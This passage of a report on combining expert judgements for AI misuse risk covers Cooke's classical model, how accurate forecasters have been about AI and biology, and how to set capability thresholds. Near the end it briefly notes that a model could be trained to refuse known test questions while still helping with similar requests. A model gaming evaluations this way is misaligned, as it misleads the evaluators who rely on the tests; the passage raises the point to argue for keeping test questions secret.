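gap = 2 × N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values in a bin, p is the expected share, and an empty bin adds nothing. For the detective:

20 × (0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45)) ≈ 1.5

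The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A gap of 1.5 gives a score of 0.68, and the engineer's gap of 6.2 gives 0.10.

The score falls steeply as misses accumulate. If three true values had fallen in each of the engineer's outer bins and two in each of the inner ones, the score would have been about 0.002. Differences among high scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane (2021) show in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because ten answers cannot be divided exactly into the expected shares. They describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges on all ten questions but score 0.83 and 0.39. The second expert scores lower because four of that expert's medians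 are exactly right, and the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower bin.

Calibration alone would reward very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how far an expert's distribution departs from one that is spread evenly over that range:

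information = the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the whole range that a bin covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is then proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff:

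weight ∝ calibration × information, or zero below the cutoff

If the detective's information score is 0.23 and the engineer's is 1.15, the products are about 0.15 and 0.12. The detective gets 57% of the weight and the engineer 43%, so the engineer's narrow ranges make up for most of the poorer calibration. With a calibration cutoff of 0.2, the detective would get all the weight.

The analyst usually tries different cutoffs and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, even when none of the experts scored well. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) re-examined a panel on political violence. All 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the weight.

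### Whether performance weights are better

In an early comparison, performance weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. The comparison also judged the weights by the same formula that had produced them.

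Robert Clemen therefore tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. The quantities a panel is convened to estimate seldom become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions instead. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

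Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The test then uses this forecast to predict the removed toss, which was tails. Removing one of the heads has the opposite effect, so the combined forecast always favours the wrong outcome for the removed toss.

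The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness in the weights, which partly reflect luck when they are based on a few questions. If the coin is fair, a new toss would go against the 68% forecast only half the time, even though a forecast of 50% would be better.

Colson and Cooke later held back more questions, setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. When Cooke and colleagues extended the set to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

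These tests answer Clemen's objection, but they still use the model's own score, and performance weighting scored higher only because it gave narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A team that mainly worries about rare, very harmful outcomes might reasonably prefer equal weights, which were better calibrated. An earlier analysis of 62 studies used a different measure and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of predictions.

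Performance weights can also do worse than equal weights. In one of the 33 studies, their combined score on held-back questions was less than half as high. They help most when at least one panel member is very well calibrated. In the reef study, they narrowed the ranges and left calibration about the same, and Hemming and colleagues warn that even this improvement is not guaranteed.

### How many seed questions are enough

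*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements, but most panels answer about ten seed questions.

Ten questions may still be enough to find large differences. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether such gaps could be luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score would beat the typical shuffled panel's in about half of the studies. It did so in 42. A short test can therefore identify people whose ranges are far too narrow,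 but it cannot rank good experts precisely.

The seed questions also have to be different enough from one another. In the political violence panel, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would have made an expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that on this panel and two similar ones, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. A test on AI misuse could easily have the same problem if many of its questions depended on how capable one new model turned out to be.

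Calleo's simulations suggest that weighting experts in proportion to their scores, without a cutoff, can reduce the problems caused by a short test. This method reduced errors on new questions by 14–19% compared with equal weights, while weights with an optimised cutoff gained little or nothing. The experts were simulated, but the result makes sense because a cutoff can remove a good expert who was unlucky on the test.

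### Seed questions for a mixed panel

A mixed panel has to decide which fields the seed questions come from. If they are all about software flaws, a detective may do badly and lose influence over the estimate of how many gangs exist. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection from each discipline or, if resources allow, separate panels with their own seed questions. But a balanced test measures how well people do across all the fields, so a generalist who is fairly good at everything could outweigh the detective on a question about gangs, which belongs mostly to the detective's field.

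Weights that vary by step would be better. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 seed (test) questions for a typical one-day workshop. If each of the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware model had its own set of 15, the panel would have to answer 150 questions before it started work. Three sets of 15, on offenders, technical steps and payments, would be more practical, but that is still 45 questions, nearly as many as the 50 estimates the panel was there to give.

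A study of a panel of language models provides some evidence for setting weights by subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and that Cooke's weights, set separately for each subject, had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models. Human experts may resemble the strong models on questions in their own fields and the unreliable models on other questions.

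Cooke's model also has a version that needs no extra questions. It combines each expert's overall calibration score with their information score on the question at hand. A detective who gives a very wide range for a model's coding ability therefore gets less weight on that question. The method depends on people knowing the limits of their knowledge, because an outsider who is confidently wrong gains weight.

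The best seed questions are about the experts' own subject and have answers that will appear soon after the workshop. Police could predict figures in the next annual fraud report, machine-learning researchers the benchmark scores of a model about to be released, and insurers the average ransom their clients will pay next quarter. Questions about past events are easier to find, but people may know the answers or look them up. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody knows how much a seed question can differ from the real question and still be a useful test.

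The test questions should have the same format as the real questions. The classical model is designed for questions about quantities, and Hanea and Nane advise against mixing these with questions about yes-or-no events in one test. Threat models contain both kinds of question, but an organiser can often turn a probability into a quantity by asking, for example, how many of the next 1,000 fraudulent calls will lead to a payment.

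### One vote per person or per field

Most teams will not have enough seed questions to weight a mixed panel by performance. They still have to decide whether to count each person or each field equally.

Suppose a panel has eight security engineers who estimate that there are 20 gangs, two detectives who say 80 and two machine-learning researchers who say 50. The mean is 35 if each person gets one vote and 50 if each field does. The first figure is lower largely because the organisers found engineers easier to recruit.

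The right choice depends on how closely the errors within a field are related. If experts are equally accurate, a group of n people is worth this many independent experts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here c is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each person should get a full vote if c is 0, but each field should get only one vote in total if c is 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight engineers count as about 1.8 independent experts and each pair counts as about 1.3. Weighting the fields by these numbers gives an estimate of 47 gangs, which is much closer to the result of one vote per field than to that of one vote per person.

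This calculation assumes that all three fields are equally good at counting gangs. If the detectives' errors were typically half as large as everyone else's, they would get four times the weight and the estimate would rise to about 63. A team without seed questions can only guess at such differences, but it can at least leave people out of the average on questions they know very little about.

The same reasoning applies to discussion groups whose members have converged, as they did in the malware pilot. The pilot's combined estimate of 55% comes from giving each group one vote.

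### Shared sources

Experts often agree because they have read the same thing. If three people rely on one report and estimate 60 gangs, and a fourth has separate evidence and estimates 20, the mean is 50. That mean counts the report three times, even though each of the three gave an honest estimate. Counting the report once gives 40.

According to Cooke and colleagues, Wilson studied older panels that had used Cooke's method and found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors. Errors may be more correlated for AI misuse, because most specialists have read the same few public studies. Organisers can increase the correlation by giving every expert the same starting figure, as SaferAI did with its 25% baseline. An analyst who averages the panel's estimate with police statistics that the panel had already used counts those statistics twice.

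Averaging can understate a risk when the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose the initial estimate of the chance that a certain type of company suffers a voice-cloning fraud this year was 1%. A detective who has seen a rise in complaints now says 5%, and a researcher who has tested the latest voice software also says 5%. If both are relying on the same news story, the combined estimate should stay at 5%. If their evidence is independent, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, and together they raise the chance to about 22%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 5% in either case.

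On a mixed panel, some experts are likely to agree because they relied on the same sources, and others because independent evidence led them to similar estimates. Nobody can tell which from the estimates alone, so organisers should ask experts to list the main sources behind each one. The analyst can then combine the estimates twice, once counting every expert separately and once counting each group that shares a source as one person. If the two results fall on different sides of a limit, the panel needs to find out how much of its evidence is independent before anyone relies on either result.

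## How accurate different kinds of experts have been

Organisers who have no time to test their own panel can look at how accurate similar people have been. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked to compare domain scientists, superforecasters and people who follow AI closely, and no group has been reliable on every kind of question.

### Forecasts of epidemic risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included academics from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 27 of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

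The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls this the baseline, but the experts assumed nothing in particular about AI, so it includes whatever help from AI they already expected by 2028.

The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached some ability by early 2026. Their median forecast rose to 1.5% in several of these, including one in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

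Most participants thought no model would match that team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. A model that could match the team in April was probably not far off in February, so the experts misjudged the AI of the time almost as much as its future progress. A machine-learning researcher who had tried the newest models might have quickly corrected them.

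The mistake also affected their estimate of the risk. An expert who gave both median figures could not have put the chance of a model matching the virologists by early 2026 above 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already amounts to 0.3%.

The Institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the earlier panel had forecast if AI could pass, even though the question now also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some forecasters may not have known about o3's result, and others may have thought that a test of written answers mattered less than the earlier panel had assumed. Experts' answers to "what if AI could do this?" may be a poor guide to what experts will believe once it can.

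The original panel was fairly optimistic about countermeasures. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and guarded against attempts to bypass safeguards, and major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

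These conditional figures are probably imprecise. The experts thought an epidemic was more likely if AI passed a written test (1.5%) than if it let half of all non-experts make a virus (1.25%), although making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. They may have assumed that a model that could pass the test would also help skilled people, or the difference may be noise.

### Forecasts of the novice trial

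Forecasts of how much AI helps beginners are easier to check. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to use language models, with safety filters turned off, as well as the internet.

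Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete three core tasks. These were the median forecasts, with the assumptions Active Site had made when it planned the trial:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
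|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The two groups of novices differed by a single success (P = 0.759), so the result is no evidence that the models did harm. But only four of the 77 novices with a language model succeeded, far fewer than almost anyone expected. Even if each had had a 16% chance of success, as the median superforecaster thought, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been only about 0.4%.

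The virologists look much worse than the superforecasters, but most of their error had nothing to do with AI. A forecast for the language-model group can be wrong about how beginners do on their own, or about how much the models add:

error with models = error without models + error about the difference

The virologists' median was about 35 percentage points too high. Of that, 23 points came from overestimating novices who had only the internet, and 11 from overestimating what the models would add. The superforecasters' total error was about 11 points, with one point from the novices and nine from the models. The two groups were almost equally wrong about AI and differed mainly because the virologists overestimated beginners, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn.

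The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's and got a P value of 0.065 for the language-model group and 0.179 for the internet-only group. The superforecasters' forecasts did not differ significantly from those of all the domain experts combined either (P = 0.239 and 0.727). When the researchers resampled the respondents, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The order is probably real, but a sample of 17 virologists is too small to confirm it.

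The trial was also too small to measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The superforecasters had expected a doubling, which this result does not rule out. The trial shows much more clearly that forecasters overestimated how many people would finish.

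Poor forecasts partly caused this weakness. Active Site chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group would succeed. At the rate it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site also misjudged which tasks would be hard, despite having consulted experts and run a pilot. One task that people traditionally learn from a mentor was easier than it had expected.

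The results were more favorable to the models on less demanding measures. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. Forecasters who expected models to be of some use may therefore have been right, even though they were wrong about the main result.

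Between the second and eighth weeks, novices without language models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while novices with models became less convinced that it had. Most forecasters, like the novices without models, were judging help they had not received.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked them again about the risk of an epidemic. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

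Such a small change is reasonable if the success rate of novices is only one part of the risk, because other factors, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, would stay the same. Before they knew the results, the forecasters had estimated the risk if a later trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected five times as much success in the laboratory to only about double the risk.

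The forecasters' estimates of the epidemic risk also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues think this suggests that seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts brought more consensus. But everyone saw both, so it is unclear how much of the change came from learning from the trial and how much from deferring to the group. Another 12 people did not reply, and it is unknown whether their estimates would have converged too.

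The forecasters may also have overcorrected. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, they predicted a median success rate of 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, that range amounts to about one novice. Their median forecast for 2030 was only 11%. They seem to have anchored strongly on the old result, even though the trial's participants had used models from mid-2025.

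### Forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a longer record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On four questions about AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
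| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong, giving the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% from the other group, but they too put each outcome below 50%. The four questions are not independent tests, because faster general progress in AI would produce all four surprises at once.

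Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, though the superforecasters were closer. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

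Superforecasters may expect less change than specialists do. This would make them look accurate when a technology stalls and inaccurate when it advances quickly, so a record drawn only from AI benchmarks, or only from trials in which little happened, would misrepresent their skill.

The typical participant was also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

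Later forecasts were also too slow. The Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to question experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Hardly anyone seems to have expected such a result so soon, although it doesn't make 60% a bad forecast, since the question covered any date up to 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

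Those researchers' forecast appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected that by the end of 2026, models would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, and models reached that level in April.

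Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But this conclusion is based on one participant's selection of forecasts, not a systematic score. Todd also suggests that developments the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. A threat model based on a literal reading of their dates could therefore place developments far too early.

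Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to not having fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This matters for any panel that looks at benchmarks, because a model that solves very few tasks may be closer to solving most of them than its score suggests.

Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would be by the end of the year. Most had some experience with AI, usually five years or less. Their median prediction for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a benchmark of real software problems, predicting 88% when the best model scored 80.9%. On Cybench, the hacking exercises that SaferAI uses in its threat models, they predicted 62%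 and the result was 82%.

The forecasters had volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group with such views will look skilful in a year of rapid progress, whether or not it is. However, the forecasters who held this view predicted no better than the rest of the group.

Superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than subject experts. In the computer-worm study, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable moderately skilled hackers to develop exploits good enough for a computer worm. The median superforecaster chose 2029, and the median cybersecurity expert chose 2031. Neither date has passed, and the researchers do not think AI has reached this level. But both forecasts now look too late, because Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of known flaws, while an earlier Claude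 model produced only two for the same set in several hundred attempts.

### Too slow on tests, too high on help

In biology, experts and superforecasters expected AI to pass a difficult test years later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help novices. The two forecasts came from different panels, but the Institute recruited similar kinds of people for both.

Forecasters may have made both errors because they overestimated how closely test scores track practical help. If so, they would have expected high scores only once AI was useful in a laboratory, and useful help as soon as scores were high. But according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, forecasters in social science also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments, so the error about novices may have little to do with AI.

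Forecasters have also sometimes underestimated AI's practical effects. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Most of the longitudinal panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and it assisted with 5.7%. Paying customers can choose tasks on which AI works well, whereas Active Site's novices had to complete the tasks they were given. The evidence that forecasters overestimate how much AI helps novices comes from one trial with models that are now more than a year old.

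The same forecast can look too high or too low depending on how the question defines success. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much models help non-experts. But a company can raise a rating because of test scores or caution, without any trial of non-experts. Someone who used Active Site's results instead might conclude that the respondents had been too worried.

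In a threat model, an error about when harm will increase does not cancel an error about how much it will increase. Suppose a panel expects AI to raise voice-cloning gangs' yearly takings from $20 million to $60 million from 2031, but the necessary ability arrives in 2027 and raises takings only to $30 million. The panel's forecast will be $10 million a year too low from 2027 through 2030 and $30 million a year too high after that. Organisers should therefore ask separately when a model will reach a given test score and how much harm would follow, and record the errors in each forecast.

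### Why nobody can score forecasts of rare catastrophes

A forecast of an epidemic is much harder to check than a forecast of a benchmark score. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is 99.7% likely if the lower figure is right and 98.5% likely if the higher one is, so it favours the lower figure only very slightly. After n years without an epidemic:

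evidence for the lower figure = (0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ

After ten years without an epidemic, this ratio is about 1.13. It would take nearly 250 such years to reach 20 to 1, even if the risk stayed the same. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by five to one, but would still leave a fair chance that the expert who said 0.3% was right.

Researchers could get the same amount of evidence in one year from about 250 unrelated risks, each with the same two rival forecasts. But this would mainly test whether people exaggerate rare events in general, not whether they understand epidemics.

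Accurate forecasts on ordinary questions offer limited reassurance about highly consequential ones. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

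Many questions in a threat model are also conditional, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition is never met. The worm study's forecast was conditional on researchers having run a trial with moderately skilled hackers. If nobody runs one, the forecast may remain unscored even after AI has the ability. A warning may also lead people to prevent the harm it describes. If governments screen DNA orders because of a forecast 1.25% risk and no epidemic follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the screening may have worked.

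Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions seems to have little relation to their views on catastrophe. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the novice trial best, of whom ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median for the epidemic risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70.

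### Whom to ask about what

People who follow AI closely have the best record of predicting when it will reach an ability, but working in the field is not enough, as shown by the researchers who did not expect a major mathematical result until 2054. An organiser should put a simple extension of the current trend beside the panel's forecasts and ask anyone whose forecast differs from it to explain why. The panel also needs up-to-date test results before it starts, so that nobody predicts an ability for 2030 that a model already has.

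Superforecasters have predicted what beginners can achieve better than virologists have, but only in one trial. A panel still needs virologists because they can explain why an experiment fails, which superforecasters can't, and the panel needs that knowledge to decide what to test. It would be sensible for virologists to describe the obstacles and for everyone to estimate the success rate after seeing the results of past trials. A small trial with real novices would be even better.

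Using several forecasters may matter more than choosing between superforecasters and specialists. In the tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports combining estimates even when the organisers don't know who is most accurate. Combining them doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

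AI models are now also candidates for a panel. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Their record is therefore more useful for questions such as how large next year's fraud losses will be than for questions about what would happen if criminals gained a new ability.

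None of these AI studies reports separate accuracy figures for police officers or intelligence analysts, so it is unknown whether they are better calibrated than anyone else about how many criminals will use AI, or how often. Their access to cases is a good reason to ask them, but it isn't evidence that their probabilities are accurate. A police force could cheaply start a record of its fraud investigators' accuracy by having them predict the AI-related figures in the FBI's next annual report.

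## Turning combined estimates into thresholds

A combined estimate describes how much harm a panel expects. To turn it into a rule for action, a team also needs a limit on the harm it will tolerate. The team can then work out what level of model ability would push expected harm past that limit, and choose a test that detects this ability early enough for someone to act.

Experts can estimate the harm and help to design the test, but where to set the limit is a value judgement. According to an OECD (2025) meeting summary, some members of an OECD expert group noted in November 2024 that people can assess the level of a risk with evidence, whereas how much risk to tolerate is a normative question. A virologist knows more than most people about how likely an epidemic is, but has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

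### From a limit to a trigger

The experts' median forecasts in the biorisk survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues provide numbers for an example. They concern human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Suppose that each such epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people:

expected deaths per year = yearly probability × deaths per epidemic

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Expected deaths per year | Added by the new ability |
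|---|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% | 300 | |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 950 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 100 |

Suppose a government sets a hypothetical limit of 500 expected deaths a year added by new AI abilities. AI that enabled half of non-experts would exceed that limit without safeguards but stay well below it with them.

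The government also needs to know at what point between zero and half the added deaths reach 500. The experts did not estimate this, so the simplest assumption is a straight line, on which every percentage point of non-experts adds 19 deaths (950 ÷ 50):

trigger = 50% × limit ÷ deaths added at 50%

This gives 50% × 500 ÷ 950, or about 26% of non-experts.

Some evidence supports the straight line. Forecasters expected the yearly risk to rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded in a laboratory trial with AI and 5% succeeded without it. That is 400 extra deaths for a 20-point difference in success rates, and the straight line gives 380. The match is partly luck, since the trial's tasks covered only part of the work of making a virus. An organiser should ask about several levels of ability, as SaferAI did for hacking, because the risk could stay nearly flat at first and then rise steeply.

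The shape of the line also affects whether a single threshold makes sense. Participants in the OECD meeting thought thresholds might suit risks that rise substantially once they pass a certain value, and gave speed limits as an example. If the risk rises evenly, a model that enables 25% of non-experts is hardly safer than one that enables 27%, and adding safeguards in several steps is more sensible.

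Some assumptions in this example make the risk look too low. The survey asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so 100,000 is the minimum. If the average epidemic of this kind killed a million people, the trigger would fall to 2.6%, and AI would add 1,000 deaths a year even with safeguards. The safeguards also included laws requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A developer should not count on the whole reduction unless governments have passed these laws.

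### How disagreement moves the trigger

The figure of 950 comes from the median answers, and individual experts can be far from the median. In this table, expert C gives the survey's figure and the other four are invented:

| Expert | Deaths added per year if AI enables half of non-experts | Trigger for a limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Never |
| B | 300 | 83% |
| C | 950 | 26% |
| D | 2,000 | 13% |
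| E | 5,000 | 5% |

The trigger is 26% if it is based on the median of the five estimates, and 15% if it is based on their mean of 1,670 deaths. The choice of aggregation rule alone therefore moves the trigger by 11 percentage points.

With a trigger of 26%, a model that enables 20% of non-experts passes, although D and E both think it exceeds the limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises companies' thresholds for such yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat everything below the line as safe, and recommends using probabilities instead. For example, a government could require action once there is at least a 20% chance that AI adds more than 500 deaths a year. If all five experts get equal weight, E's opinion alone is enough, so the trigger is 5%. If the government requires a chance of more than 50%,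 three experts have to agree, so the trigger is 26%. How much certainty to require is another value judgement, because it depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

Sometimes a disagreement does not need a precise answer. Suppose experts cannot agree on how likely offenders are to defeat the safeguards entirely, beyond the failures they have already allowed for. If that probability is q, the added deaths are:

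100 × (1 − q) + 950 × q

The total reaches 500 when q is about 47%. An expert who puts q at 5% and one who puts it at 30% can therefore both accept a release with safeguards under this limit.

### Choosing a test, a margin and a lead time

The most direct test would be to give the model to novices and count how many succeed. They could not safely make a real influenza virus, so they would attempt a harmless substitute task, and laboratory scientists would have to judge how closely it resembles the real one.

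Chance affects the result of any such trial. Suppose 77 people take part, as in the language-model group of Active Site's trial, and none of them could succeed without AI. If the model enables 26% of novices to succeed, about 20 of the 77 should do so, but there is a 4% chance that 13 or fewer will. A developer that wants to catch such a model at least 95% of the time must therefore set its threshold at 14 successes rather than 20.

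Models also improve while the developer is preparing. If the share of novices they enable rises by two percentage points a month, and safeguards take four months to build, the developer has to start work at 18%. With the same allowance for chance, it should start when nine of the 77 succeed.

With this margin, a model that enables only 12% of novices, less than half of the limit, would set off a false alarm more than half the time. A larger trial reduces this problem. With 300 participants, the developer could set the alarm at 43 successes, or about 14%, compared with 12% in the smaller trial.

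An eight-week trial is too slow and expensive to run for every new model, so developers need cheaper tests to decide when to run one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* recommends several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold. Benchmarks can measure biological knowledge, and biosafety experts can probe whether a model produces workable ideas for a weapon. Domain scientists can identify the steps that hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials and fixing failed experiments, and the brief recommends testing those steps too.

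A test can lose its value once a company has a reason to do well on it. A developer could train a model to refuse the known test questions even though it still helps with similar requests, so evaluators should keep some of their questions secret.

The team also has to decide over what period to count the harm. Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting capability thresholds for misuse should consider about six to 12 months. They cite an estimate that freely downloadable models are about six months behind the best ones, and offenders can switch to those models and remove the safeguards. In the example, AI adds 475 expected deaths in six months and 950 in a year, so if the limit were 500 deaths per release, the model would pass over six months but fail over a year. Their argument is reasonable for judging what one company's safeguards can achieve, but it is a poor basis for a government's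 limit on total harm, because people would keep dying after offenders switched to another model.

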